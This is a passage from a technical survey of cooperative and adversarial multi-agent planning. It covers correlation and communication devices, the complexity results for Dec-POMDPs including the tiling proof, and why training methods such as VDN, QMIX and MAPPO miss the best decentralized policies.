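### Sequential games: sharing a seed or sharing observations

When a game has several steps, teammates may also want to tell each other what they have seen. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares three arrangements. With no device, each teammate randomizes independently. With a correlation device, the teammates receive a joint plan before play and do not communicate afterwards. With a communication device, they also report their observations to a mediator during play, and it recommends their actions. Teammates have no reason to lie to the mediator or disobey it, since they all want the same outcome.

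Farina compares the joint plans to a set of envelopes, and the team uses a secret seed to pick one. The opponent may learn something about the choice from the team's early actions, and the best mixture of plans accounts for this.

Celli and Gatti use a game with a spy to separate the two kinds of loss. The opponent picks one of m actions, and a spy on the team sees which. The spy cannot act, but every other teammate must pick the same action as the opponent. With ten actions, two teammates who act and one spy, the team's best chances of winning are:

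| Arrangement | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No device | 1/100 |
| Correlation device | 1/10 |
| Communication device | 1 |

The seed makes the two acting teammates pick the same action, but they need the spy's report to know which one to pick. So the lack of shared randomness and the lack of information each reduce this team's payoff by a factor of ten.

The worst-case ratio of a team's value with a communication device to its value with a correlation device grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible endings. For three-player games with 2,048 endings, it is above 45. In randomly generated games of that size, Celli and Gatti measured an average ratio below 2. The losses were larger when players could see less of what had happened.

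### How hard the three values are to compute

A communication device gives the team the highest value, and this value is also the easiest to compute. The team acts like a single player that remembers everything its members have seen, so linear programming finds the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

For a correlation device, the difficulty depends on whether the game has several steps. In a one-shot game, a linear program over the team's joint actions is enough, although it becomes very large for big teams. In a sequential game, the program needs a variable for every joint plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the situations that the agents may face. Celli and Gatti show that the problem is FNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any search problem whose solutions are easy to check. They avoid listing all the plans by adding them one at a time:

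1. Solve the game with the few joint plans found so far.
2. Take the opponent's best strategy in that restricted game, and find the joint plan that does best against it.
3. Add this plan and repeat, until the best plan is already on the list.

Step 2 is hard because the agents have to plan for acting on separate observations, even against a fixed opponent. But the final mixture can be small, since the team never needs more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of actions. Within an hour, the method solved three-player games with more than 2,000 endings, whereas games with more than 16,000 endings could be solved when the team had a communication device. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) note in a survey of this work, in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, that later methods are efficient when the teammates' information differs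 only slightly.

Without a device to coordinate the agents' randomization, computing the team-maxmin value is FNP-hard even in one-shot games. The team's payoff contains products of unknown probabilities, so linear programming no longer applies. Approximating the value is hard too. One method checks every way of building the agents' policies from a limited number of equally likely draws. With three players and ten actions, it would have to check more than 2⁸⁷ combinations to come within 0.1 of the best value.

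Basilico and colleagues had more success with a general-purpose optimizer, which solved most three-player games with up to 15 actions exactly and found good approximations with up to 130. For larger games, they used a linear program to find the best policy for one teammate at a time while the others kept theirs. This came very close to the optimizer's results with three players, but it has to start from random policies. In the treasure game, if both agents start by always opening the left door, neither can guarantee more than 0 by changing alone, so the method makes no progress.

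Finding some Nash equilibrium is easier than finding the best one for the team. Anagnostides and colleagues repeatedly compute the opponent's best reply and let each teammate adjust its probabilities slightly to do better against it. A linear program then completes the result with a mixed strategy for the opponent. The time needed to come within ε of an equilibrium grows polynomially in 1/ε. If the required precision is exponentially fine, the problem is complete for CLS, a class of problems that combine local search with continuous functions and for which no efficient general algorithm is known. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is CLS-complete even with two teammates.

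*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) extends the method to several independent opponents, such as poachers in the same reserve. Each opponent's payoff depends only on its own action and the team's, so the method doesn't have to treat the opponents as one player, which would make the number of joint replies grow exponentially. But none of these Nash algorithms guarantees a good result for the team, since the agents can be in equilibrium while both keep opening the wrong door.

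If the teammates have different payoffs, each must also have an incentive to follow the plan. Zhang requires the team's plan to be a correlated equilibrium given what the opponent does. Finding any such plan is PPAD-complete, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. Linear programming works for a class of games that includes all games in which teammates have identical payoffs.

### Keeping the seed secret

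A seed agreed before play raises the value the team can guarantee from v_ind to v_cor only if the opponent does not know the seed. If the opponent learns it before acting, the averaging argument applies again, as Brice and colleagues show, and the team cannot guarantee more than v_ind, however it uses the seed.

A team that doesn't know about the leak can do much worse than v_ind. In the treasure game, an opponent with the seed knows which door both agents will open and hides the treasure behind the other. The team earns nothing, whereas it would still have earned 1/4 with private coins.

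The seed may be worth using even if it is likely to leak. Suppose the opponent learns it with probability ε and otherwise knows nothing about it. In the matching game, the shared plan then wins with probability (1 − ε)/m, compared with 1/m^(n−1) for separate draws. The shared plan is better as long as

ε < 1 − 1/m^(n−2)

With three players, the limit is 50% for two actions and 90% for ten.

Farina suggests that teammates who cannot meet just before the game could seed a random number generator from a common clock. An opponent that can read the same clock and knows the team's program could run the generator too, so the agents could instead combine the time with a secret key installed in advance. However, an opponent that copies the key from one agent can predict the whole team in every later round. Agents that generate their own fresh randomness avoid this risk because they don't rely on a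 stored key.

Private randomness does not protect a team that hides only some of its members' policies. In a version of the treasure game with many teammates, an opponent can limit the team to 1/4 if it knows how often just two of them open each door. Schulman and Vazirani point out that when two agents draw separately, there is always a door for which the probability that both open it is at most 1/4.

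In repeated games, a team may be able to create its own shared random seed. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) analyses teams whose members randomize privately, with no explicit shared source of randomness, against an opponent that may observe past play imperfectly. If teammates can see one another's earlier random actions and the opponent cannot, the team can use those actions as a seed for later rounds. Playing randomly enough to produce the seed may lower the team's payoff in the earlier rounds.

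## How hard it is to compute the best separate policies

A team with one shared reward and no opponent always has a best product policy that uses no randomness. In the worst case, finding that policy takes far longer than finding the best policy for a single controller, even though the controller has many more policies to choose from.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. They work with yes-or-no questions, so the question here is whether any policy earns an expected reward of at least some threshold K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard. Five classes matter, and each contains the ones before it:

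- P: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for a description of length n.
- NP: problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.
- NEXP: problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

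A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

| Who decides, and what they see | Model | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the state | MDP | P-complete |
| One controller with partial observations | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, each with its own observations | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |

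Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the first two results in 1987, and Bernstein and colleagues proved the third. All three assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without this limit, a problem could have a horizon of a trillion steps, which takes only 13 digits to write, and a policy for it might be too long to write down even in exponential time. The limit is needed only to show that the problems belong to their complexity classes, and they are at least as hard without it.

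### Why a smaller set can be harder to search

Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and they act three times, the first time before observing anything. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) describes each agent's deterministic policy as a tree, with an action at the root and a branch for each observation. The agent must choose an action at 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points in this tree, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 policies, and the pair has 128² = 16,384 joint policies.

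A controller receives both agents' observations, which can combine in four ways at each step. Over three steps, it must plan for 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations with four joint actions in each, so it has 4²¹ possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion. With a fourth step, the separate agents have about a billion pairs of policies and the controller has about 10⁵¹ policies.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) uses rough counts of this kind to explain why partial observation makes planning harder. The controller has the easier problem despite its larger count, because what it does after one joint history places no restriction on what it does after another. It can therefore work backwards from the last step, comparing four joint actions for each of the 21 joint histories, which takes only 84 comparisons.

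When agents act separately, agent 1 must act the same way after hearing "left" whether agent 2 heard "left" or "right". Changing one of agent 1's actions therefore changes the joint action after several joint histories, which may help in some and hurt in others. In the CHSH game, for example, a controller can meet each of the four winning conditions separately, while separate agents must choose four bits that together meet as many conditions as possible. With many possible observations, finding the best separate policies is NP-hard even for two agents that act only once.

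In longer problems, a controller can summarize everything it has observed as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. But an agent acting alone must also predict its teammates' actions, which depend on histories it has not seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a belief shared by all the agents.

### The tiling proof

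Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem belongs to NEXP by treating a joint policy as the proposed solution. The horizon is shorter than the number of states, so each agent has at most exponentially many local histories, and a computer can write down an action for each in exponential time. It then goes through every sequence of joint observations, calculates the policy's expected reward and compares it with K. For a single controller, polynomial memory is enough because the computer can explore the histories one branch at a time and reuse its memory, without ever writing down the whole policy.

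The proof that the problem is NEXP-hard uses a tiling puzzle known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle specifies a board of n × n squares, some types of tile, and which types may be next to each other horizontally and vertically. Tile 0 must go in one corner. The question is whether the board can be filled without breaking a rule. Because n is written in binary, a board 2¹⁰⁰ squares wide takes only about 100 digits to specify.

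Bernstein and colleagues convert any such puzzle into a two-agent Dec-POMDP. Each agent privately receives the address of a random square and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if

- both agents have the same square but name different tiles;
- they have neighbouring squares and name tiles that may not be neighbours;
- both have the corner square and do not name tile 0.

If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on one beforehand and never be penalized. If none exists, they always risk a penalty. Neither knows the other's square, so to be safe they must both give the same fixed answer for each square. Those answers form a tiling that must break a rule somewhere, and the agents have some chance of receiving the squares where it does. So the team can earn an expected reward of zero only if the puzzle has a solution.

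Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, points out that the proof would fail if one agent knew both squares. Suppose the board is four squares wide, only tile 1 may go to the right of tile 0, only tile 2 may go to the right of tile 1, and nothing may go to the right of tile 2. Any tile may go above any other. No row can be longer than three tiles, so the puzzle has no solution. But a controller that saw both squares would never lose a point if it named tile 0 for the left square and tile 1 for the right whenever the squares were side by side, and tile 0 for both otherwise.

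The conversion also has to keep the Dec-POMDP small. Storing both addresses in the state would require n⁴ states, which is exponential in the length of the puzzle's description. The process therefore runs in five phases:

1. **Select.** The environment picks one bit of each agent's address, along with its value, to check later.
2. **Generate.** Each agent receives its address one bit at a time. The state keeps only the two selected bits.
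3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile, and the state stores both answers.
4. **Echo.** The agents repeat their addresses bit by bit. The team loses a point if a selected bit is wrong. Meanwhile, a small automaton compares the two addresses to determine whether the squares are the same or neighbours.
5. **Test.** The team loses a point if the tiles break the rule for that pair of squares.

An agent doesn't know which of its own bits the environment will check, so any false echo risks a penalty. The agents name their tiles before the comparison starts, so they cannot use its result to choose them. The process takes 4 log₂ n + 4 steps, which is only 404 for the board 2¹⁰⁰ squares wide.

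Each agent does see the selected bit of the other's address. The agents' observations together therefore reveal the whole state, so the proof also covers this special case, called a Dec-MDP. An agent can tell that the squares differ if the bit does not match its own address, which could help the agents cheat. But neighbouring squares always have at least one address bit in common, so any given pair of them can come up without either agent being able to rule out that they have the same square. Their answers in those cases must still form one valid tiling.

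It follows that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, because P and NEXP are known to differ. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as most researchers believe, the hardest cases take more than exponential time.

### Two provers who cannot talk

Bernstein and colleagues connect their result to earlier work on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a powerful prover whose answers may be false. With one prover, the verifier can check answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1991 that with two provers that cannot communicate with each other, the verifier can check answers to any problem in NEXP.

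Police use the same principle when they question two suspects in separate rooms. A single suspect can adjust each answer to fit the previous ones, but two separated suspects must agree on a complete story in advance because neither knows what the other will be asked. In the tiling proof, the environment acts as the verifier, and the agents must agree on a tiling of the whole board even though each names only one tile.

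### Approximate solutions and infinite horizons

The tiling proof concerns only exactly optimal policies. When the board is large, agents in its Dec-POMDPs can score very close to zero without solving the puzzle. If they always name tile 0 and echo their addresses correctly, they can lose a point only when their squares are neighbours, which happens with probability below 4/n².

For other Dec-POMDPs, even approximating the best policy is hard. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite a 2003 proof by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein that this remains NEXP-hard, even for Dec-MDPs. Liu and colleagues note that for POMDPs, which have a single controller, coming within a fixed margin of the optimum is PSPACE-hard.

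With an infinite horizon, the threshold question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. This is already true of single-agent POMDPs, which are a special case of Dec-POMDPs, under several ways of measuring long-run reward. With discounting, a planner can still get within any chosen margin of the best value by ignoring rewards far enough in the future, but the remaining finite-horizon problem is hard.

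### Which restrictions make the problem easier

Goldman and Zilberstein consider two robots that want to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each always knows its own position but cannot see the other. Neither affects the other's movements, and they interact only through their shared reward for meeting. In such problems, an agent can choose its best action from its current local state and the time step alone. On a grid with 100 squares, each robot's 20-step policy is then a table with at most 2,000 entries. A computer can write down and check tables of this size in polynomial time, so the problem falls from NEXP to NP. If there is also only one meeting place and every move has the same cost, each robot can plan the quickest route by itself, and the problem is in P.

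Even a small dependence between agents can make the best separate policies harder to compute. *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) gives the example of two people who act independently except that they share a rowboat. If one takes it across a stream, the other can no longer use it. Problems in which agents interact only by changing one another's available actions are NEXP-complete in general.

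| Restriction | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| The agents' observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Each agent has a separate reward, but agents can affect one another's states and observations | NEXP-complete |
| Agents affect only which actions are available to others | NEXP-complete |
| Certain events in one agent's history affect the other's transitions | NEXP-complete, but in NP if the number of such dependencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states |
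| The observations together reveal the state, and agents interact only through a shared reward | NP-complete |
| As in the row above, with a single goal and equal action costs | P-complete |

Letting agents send messages does not make the problem easier in the worst case if messages carry a penalty, since the penalty may be so high that sending one is never worthwhile. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that its semi-decentralized model is equivalent to a Dec-POMDP with communication, so that model is no easier in the worst case either. If messages carry no penalty and always reveal the state, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, which is in P.

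Competition between teams makes the problem harder still. Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether one team can guarantee each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the other team does. If each team has at least two members, this question is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP procedure can solve if it can get the answer to any NP question in a single step. Allen reaches the same class with a weaker requirement, that the first team have a positive expected reward whenever the second team does.

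### Planning from common information

Agents often share part of their information, for example because messages arrive late. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013) developed a way to plan with this overlap. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information c, which is everything that all the agents know and know that the others know. Because the coordinator can't see an agent's private information pᵢ, it gives the agent a rule for using it, called a prescription:

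γᵢ : pᵢ → aᵢ

The agents can act without an actual coordinator at run time. Each agent knows the common information and the coordinator's strategy, so it can work out its own prescription and apply it to its private observations.

This turns the team's problem into one with a single decision-maker. The coordinator's actions are sets of prescriptions, and its belief is a probability for each combination of the state and the agents' private information:

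P(s, p₁, …, pₙ | c)

The difficulty depends on how much information the agents keep private. If agent i has |Aᵢ| actions and |Pᵢ| possible pieces of private information, it has |Aᵢ|^|Pᵢ| possible prescriptions, each assigning an action to every possible piece of private information. When the agents share everything, a prescription is a single action and the coordinator is an ordinary controller. When they share nothing, a prescription must assign an action to every possible local history, so the method saves little computation.

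Suppose that the agents in Dec-Tiger learn each other's sounds one step late. Each agent's private information is then only its latest sound, so it has 3² = 9 prescriptions, and the pair has 81. With three steps, the agents listen twice, and by the last step both know both of the first sounds. If those sounds matched, the coordinator prescribes opening the other door whatever the agent has just heard, which guarantees that the agents choose the same door. Otherwise, it prescribes listening again. The team's expected total is

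−4 + 0.745 × 17.9 − 0.255 × 2 ≈ 8.8

This lies between the 5.19 that separate agents earn without sharing and the 13.02 they would earn with immediate sharing.

The method can become unmanageable if the coordinator's belief depends on the agents' earlier policies. Suppose agent 1 has moved a box without telling anyone. Where agent 2 should expect the box to be depends on agent 1's policy, so a planner working backwards would have to consider every possible past policy. This problem doesn't arise if the common information leads to the same belief whatever the earlier policies were.

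### What partial sharing buys

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) combines this method with assumptions about the observations to find approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n is 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. A quasi-polynomial algorithm can therefore still be far too slow to run.

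The main assumption is that the agents' combined observations are informative. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the resulting distributions of observations must differ by at least γ times that amount, for some γ above zero. In Dec-Tiger, γ is 0.7 while both agents listen. Under this assumption, a planner can discard old shared observations because more recent ones soon outweigh them.

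For single-agent problems with informative observations, researchers had shown that quasi-polynomial time is the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis states that solving a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its models had disproved the hypothesis (Science Official, *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption*, 2026). If they did, faster algorithms may exist.

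Liu and colleagues extend the approach to teams that also learn what to communicate. At each step, the agents share some information automatically, decide what else to send, and then act. Their algorithms find policies within any fixed margin of the team's optimum in quasi-polynomial time for eight patterns of automatic sharing. In one pattern, all agents share their observations and actions one step late. In another, a single agent controls the state and shares immediately, while the others share their observations after a fixed delay.

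Most of these patterns need a further condition to make the choice of prescriptions at each step manageable. A common condition is that the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. This excludes games like the door game, where the reward depends on whether the actions match. When one of two agents shares immediately and the other shares one step late, no further condition is needed because only one agent has private information.

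Liu and colleagues also identify four requirements for their algorithms, and prove that the problem can be hard if any one of them fails:

- Before any extra messages, each agent must know everything that was known to the agents whose actions affect it. Otherwise the problem is PSPACE-hard, because messages may be too expensive to fill the gaps.
- Agents must use only common information to decide what to send. If they can also use private information, the problem is NP-hard.
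- Agents must not share actions that have no effect on the state. Once shared, such an action can influence what the others do, and the problem becomes NP-hard.
- If any one agent is left out, the others' combined observations must still distinguish between different beliefs about the state. Otherwise the problem is PSPACE-hard.

The second requirement is quite restrictive. Agents can still send private observations, but they cannot decide to report only when they see something unusual.

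In small experiments, Liu and colleagues' algorithm usually found policies that earned more reward when the penalty for sending messages was smaller. But in a ten-step grid problem, agents with full sharing and no penalty earned 0.15 on average, compared with 0.73 for agents that shared everything one step late and sent nothing extra. Extra information without a penalty cannot lower the best achievable reward, so the algorithm must have failed to find good policies for the agents with full sharing.

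### What the worst case means in practice

NEXP-completeness describes how difficulty grows in the hardest cases, and many problems are much easier. In five-step Dec-Tiger, each agent has 31 situations to plan for and three actions in each, which gives about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs of policies, but planning algorithms have still found the exact optimum. Allen and Zilberstein note that specialized methods can solve useful examples of problems that are NEXP-complete in general. They consider average difficulty an important open question, though even defining an average problem is hard.

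The results rule out a fast method that finds the best separate policies for every problem. Training agents together cannot remove this limit, because the planner in the tiling proof already has a complete model of the environment and can consider every agent's possible observations. Its problem is hard because the policies must work when each agent sees only its own observations. Developers of large teams therefore usually rely on methods that search only some of the possible policies, and these methods can settle on a poor one even when a much better one exists.

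## Training methods that miss the best separate policies

Agents that train together often end up with worse policies than their local observations would allow. For a team with one shared reward and no opponent, the shortfall from a central controller has two parts:

- information loss = V(controller) − V(best separate policies)
- training loss = V(best separate policies) − V(trained agents)

No training method can reduce the information loss. A better method can reduce the training loss without changing what the agents see.

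### Value decomposition

Most CTDE methods either give each agent's actions a score or adjust each agent's action probabilities directly. Methods that use scores build on Q-learning, which estimates Q(h, a), the total future reward if the agents take joint action a after joint history h. A large team has too many joint actions to score separately. Value decomposition networks (VDN) need only 50 scores for ten agents with five actions each, because they approximate the team's score by a sum:

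Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

As Amato explains, training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each usually takes its highest-scoring action and occasionally a random one.
2. The algorithm picks a stored episode and, at each step, adds up the scores of the actions the agents took.
3. It compares this sum with a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted sum of each agent's highest score at the next step.
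4. It adjusts all the agents' networks to bring the sum closer to the target.

After training, each agent takes the action that its own network scores highest. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum of the agents' scores with a mixing network that never lowers the team's score when one agent's score rises. The mixing network can use the hidden state because the agents need this network only during training.

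Both methods satisfy the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) principle, which means that if each agent takes its own highest-scoring action, their joint action has the highest team score. A third method, QPLEX, can in principle represent every set of scores that satisfies IGM.

### The XOR game

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the limits of decomposition with a very small example. In the XOR game, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and they earn a point only if their choices differ. This is the door game with the labels on one agent's doors swapped. For VDN's scores to match the payoffs, they would have to satisfy

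- Q₁(1) + Q₂(2) = 1;
- Q₁(2) + Q₂(1) = 1;
- Q₁(1) + Q₂(1) = 0;
- Q₁(2) + Q₂(2) = 0.

The first two lines add up to 2 and the last two to 0, but both totals contain the same four scores, so no solution exists.

QMIX's more flexible rule cannot represent these payoffs either. If agent 1 scores action 1 at least as high as action 2, the team's score for (1, 1) must be at least as high as its score for (2, 1), although the payoffs are 0 and 1. If agent 1 scores action 2 higher, the same problem arises with (2, 2) and (1, 2). Fu and colleagues extend the result to every method that satisfies IGM. For (1, 2) and (2, 1) to both score highest, each agent would have to score its two actions equally, and then (1, 1) and (2, 2) would score highest as well. QPLEX can get arbitrarily close to the correct payoffs by scoring one of the right pairs at 1 and the other just below it.

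### When wrong scores lead to wrong choices

A team can choose a good pair of actions without scoring every pair correctly. In the XOR game, whether it does depends on the training data. If all four pairs are equally common, the closest sum scores every pair at 1/2 and gives the agents no reason to prefer either action. Several monotonic fits tie for closest. One scores (1, 2) at 1 and the other pairs at 1/3, which leads the agents to the right choice. Another scores (2, 2) at 0 and the other pairs at 2/3, which leads both agents to choose action 1 and earn nothing.

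Fu and colleagues first trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on equal amounts of data from each pair of actions, and none learned scores that matched the payoffs. They then let the agents gather their own data, mostly by taking the actions they currently scored highest. All three methods learned a score close to 1 for one of the two right pairs, but the errors of VDN and QMIX grew as training went on. This can happen when the agents mostly play (1, 2), because VDN learns to score that pair at 1 and the mismatches (1, 1) and (2, 2) at 0. Since VDN's scores are sums, it must then score the rarely played (2, 1) at 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, although that pair earns 1. The experiment shows that these methods can still find an optimal choice, even though Fu and colleagues write that decomposition methods "fundamentally fail to converge" in the XOR game.

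A variant called weighted QMIX tolerates errors on actions that look poor. Amato notes that some choice of weights always lets the agents recover the optimal policy, but finding those weights is not guaranteed in a partially observed problem.

In other games, wrong scores do lead to wrong choices. Bhustali and colleagues analyse a system of two failed components, each with its own repair agent. Suppose that the repairs cost 1 and 2, a system failure costs 10, and one working component is enough to prevent failure. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, the scores are:

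| Who repairs | Actual reward | Closest additive score | Closest monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10 | −7.5 | −10 |
| Agent 1 only | −1 | −3.5 | −2 |
| Agent 2 only | −2 | −4.5 | −2 |
| Both | −3 | −0.5 | −2 |

The additive scores lead both agents to repair, at a cost of 3 instead of 1. The monotonic scores do too, despite the tie, because a single repair can beat no repair only if each agent scores repairing above doing nothing. If the system needed both components, the additive scores would still lead both agents to repair, and that would be the right choice.

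Bhustali and colleagues prove the additive result in general. For QMIX, they prove only that it must get some payoffs wrong, which does not rule out a good choice. For example, if the data came mostly from agent 1 repairing alone, either method could learn to keep doing that.

### Policy gradients and shared networks

Policy gradient methods skip the scores and adjust each agent's action probabilities directly. Each agent has an actor, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), and during training the team also has a centralized critic that estimates Q(h, a) from everyone's histories and actions. At each step:

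1. Each actor draws an action using only its local history.
2. The algorithm moves the critic's estimate closer to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
3. It changes each actor's parameters in the direction Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which favours actions that the critic rates highly.

Most versions subtract a baseline from the critic's estimate, so an action becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. MAPPO, a widely used version, also limits how far each update can change a policy. The agents do not need the critic once training ends.

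In the XOR game, let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose action 1. Their expected payoff is

J = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Developers often train one shared network for all the agents, because it has fewer parameters and learns from all their experience. Two agents with the same network and the same input must have p = q, so the payoff becomes 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. With separate networks, the agents can reach p = 1 and q = 0 and earn 1 every time.

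Training can find this solution because the slope of J is 1 − 2q in the direction of p and 1 − 2p in the direction of q. If both agents follow these slopes, the difference p − q grows at a rate of 2(p − q). Randomness in training creates a small initial difference, which widens until the agents settle on opposite actions. With a shared network, the difference is always zero.

The limit of 1/2 depends on how developers label the actions. In the original door game, a shared network can earn the full point by always choosing "left". Value decomposition cannot represent the payoffs under either labeling.

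Developers can keep the shared network if they add an agent identifier to its input, such as (1, 0) for agent 1 and (0, 1) for agent 2. The network can then learn a different action for each agent. The five drones from the first section could use identifiers to decide which two should climb.

Fu and colleagues tested this in Bridge, a small grid game in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge from opposite ends, so one has to step aside. Agents lose reward at each step in proportion to their distance from their goals. The observations are the same at both ends of the bridge.

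| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, shared network with identifiers | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, shared network without identifiers | −0.64 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results of QMIX and QPLEX to decomposition. They do not report whether the methods used identifiers, so parameter sharing may be part of the explanation.

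Separate networks can perform worse than a shared one because each learns from only one agent's experience. On one StarCraft map, the median win rate was 89% for a shared network with identifiers, 44% for separate networks and 35% for a shared network without identifiers. On another map, separate networks won 13% of games, while both kinds of shared network won more than 90%. Policy gradient methods can also settle on poor policies. In a simple two-player football exercise, these methods scored in at most 53% of attempts, compared with 84% to 87% for a decomposition method that rewarded exploration.

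### What a centralized critic cannot pass on

A critic that sees everything during training does not let the actors act on everything it sees. In the treasure game, only agent 1 knows which door hides the treasure. Suppose agent 1 always opens the right door. When the treasure is on the left, the critic gives agent 2's "left" a value of 1 and "right" a value of 0, and when the treasure is on the right, these values are reversed. Agent 2 has the same local history in both cases, so its updates average out to 1/2 for each door. In general, an actor's average update depends on

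E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ]

which averages the critic's estimates over everything that agent i cannot observe.

The critic also evaluates the agents' current policies. Amato stresses that it estimates the value of the separate policies, not of a centralized one, which is appropriate because the separate policies are the ones training has to improve. But a good joint action can then look bad while the other agents still behave poorly. Under suitable assumptions, training with a centralized critic converges to a local optimum, where no small change helps, even though a much better policy may exist.

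The Climb Game, an older test problem that Bhustali and colleagues also use, has such a local optimum. Two agents each choose among three actions and receive the same reward:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1 earns an average of −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C, so it learns to choose C. Agent 2's best response to C is B, and agent 1's best response to B is also B. The agents then earn 7 per round, and if either one switches to A alone, they earn −30 for that round.

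In the Climb Game, agents with separate actors and a centralized critic usually earned 175 over 25 rounds, or 7 per round. Two methods that chose joint actions directly always earned the maximum of 275. The game gives the agents nothing to observe, and two separate agents could also earn 275 by choosing A every time, so the difference of 100 is due entirely to training.

### Updating together or in turn

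Agents can also interfere with each other by updating at the same time. In a game based on an example in *ACPO*, two agents earn nothing if both choose A, one point if exactly one chooses B, and −10 if both choose B. If both start with A, each would gain by switching to B while the other stays with A. If both switch at once, they lose 10 points, and both switch back at the next update.

Large updates cause the cycle. If each agent chooses B with a small probability and changes that probability gradually, simultaneous updates amount to an ordinary gradient step on the team's expected reward. Agents that start with the same small probability both raise it to 1/12, beyond which the reward would fall. Small random differences then grow, as in the XOR game, until only one agent chooses B. Limiting the size of each update, as MAPPO does, therefore reduces the risk but does not guarantee that every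 update will help.

Sequential methods such as HAPPO and HATRPO update one agent at a time, like the agents that took turns choosing best responses in the section on shared rewards. In the example, agent 1 switches to B, and agent 2 then has a reason to stay with A. Agents can still get stuck with suboptimal policies, as in the Climb Game, because only one changes its policy at a time. Updates also take longer as the team grows.

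*ACPO* (June 2026) proposes agent-chained policy optimization, which orders the agents' decisions but updates all agents simultaneously. It uses a game in which two agents earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if they choose differently. If each starts by choosing A with probability 0.6, both simultaneous and sequential updates lead to (A, A). A method that rewards randomness reaches (C, C) if the bonus is strong enough, but with a weaker one it also ends at (A, A).

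Agent-chained optimization treats the decision as if agent 1 committed to its action probabilities first and agent 2 then responded to them. Even if both agents start with A, the exact version of the method finds the best pair in two rounds:

1. Agent 2 learns a response to each possible choice by agent 1: A to A, B to B, and C to C.
2. Agent 1 compares the resulting rewards of 5, 10 and 20, and chooses C.

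The critics form a matching chain. Each agent's critic learns to predict the output of the next agent's critic, and only the last critic learns directly from the reward.

The agents don't have to exchange messages at run time. If they all see the same state, agent 2 can use a copy of agent 1's policy to calculate agent 1's action probabilities. The copy doesn't reveal which action agent 1 draws, so their joint policy is a product policy.

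The proof that the method reaches the best joint policy covers only problems with a finite set of states that every agent can see. With partial observations, agent 2 cannot calculate agent 1's probabilities exactly because they depend on a history that agent 2 has not seen. The practical version instead trains a network to predict them from agent 2's own history, and the guarantee no longer holds.

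In a simulated warehouse, this version delivered more items than MAPPO and HAPPO on every task, and its lead grew as teams increased to 12 robots. When the chained critics were removed but each agent still received the predictions, performance fell close to MAPPO's, which suggests that the gain came from how the critics assign credit. In a newer StarCraft benchmark, this version beat the other policy gradient methods but scored below QMIX in both scenarios with Zerg units. Its total number of network evaluations also grows with the square of the number of agents.

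### Measuring the loss in maintenance systems

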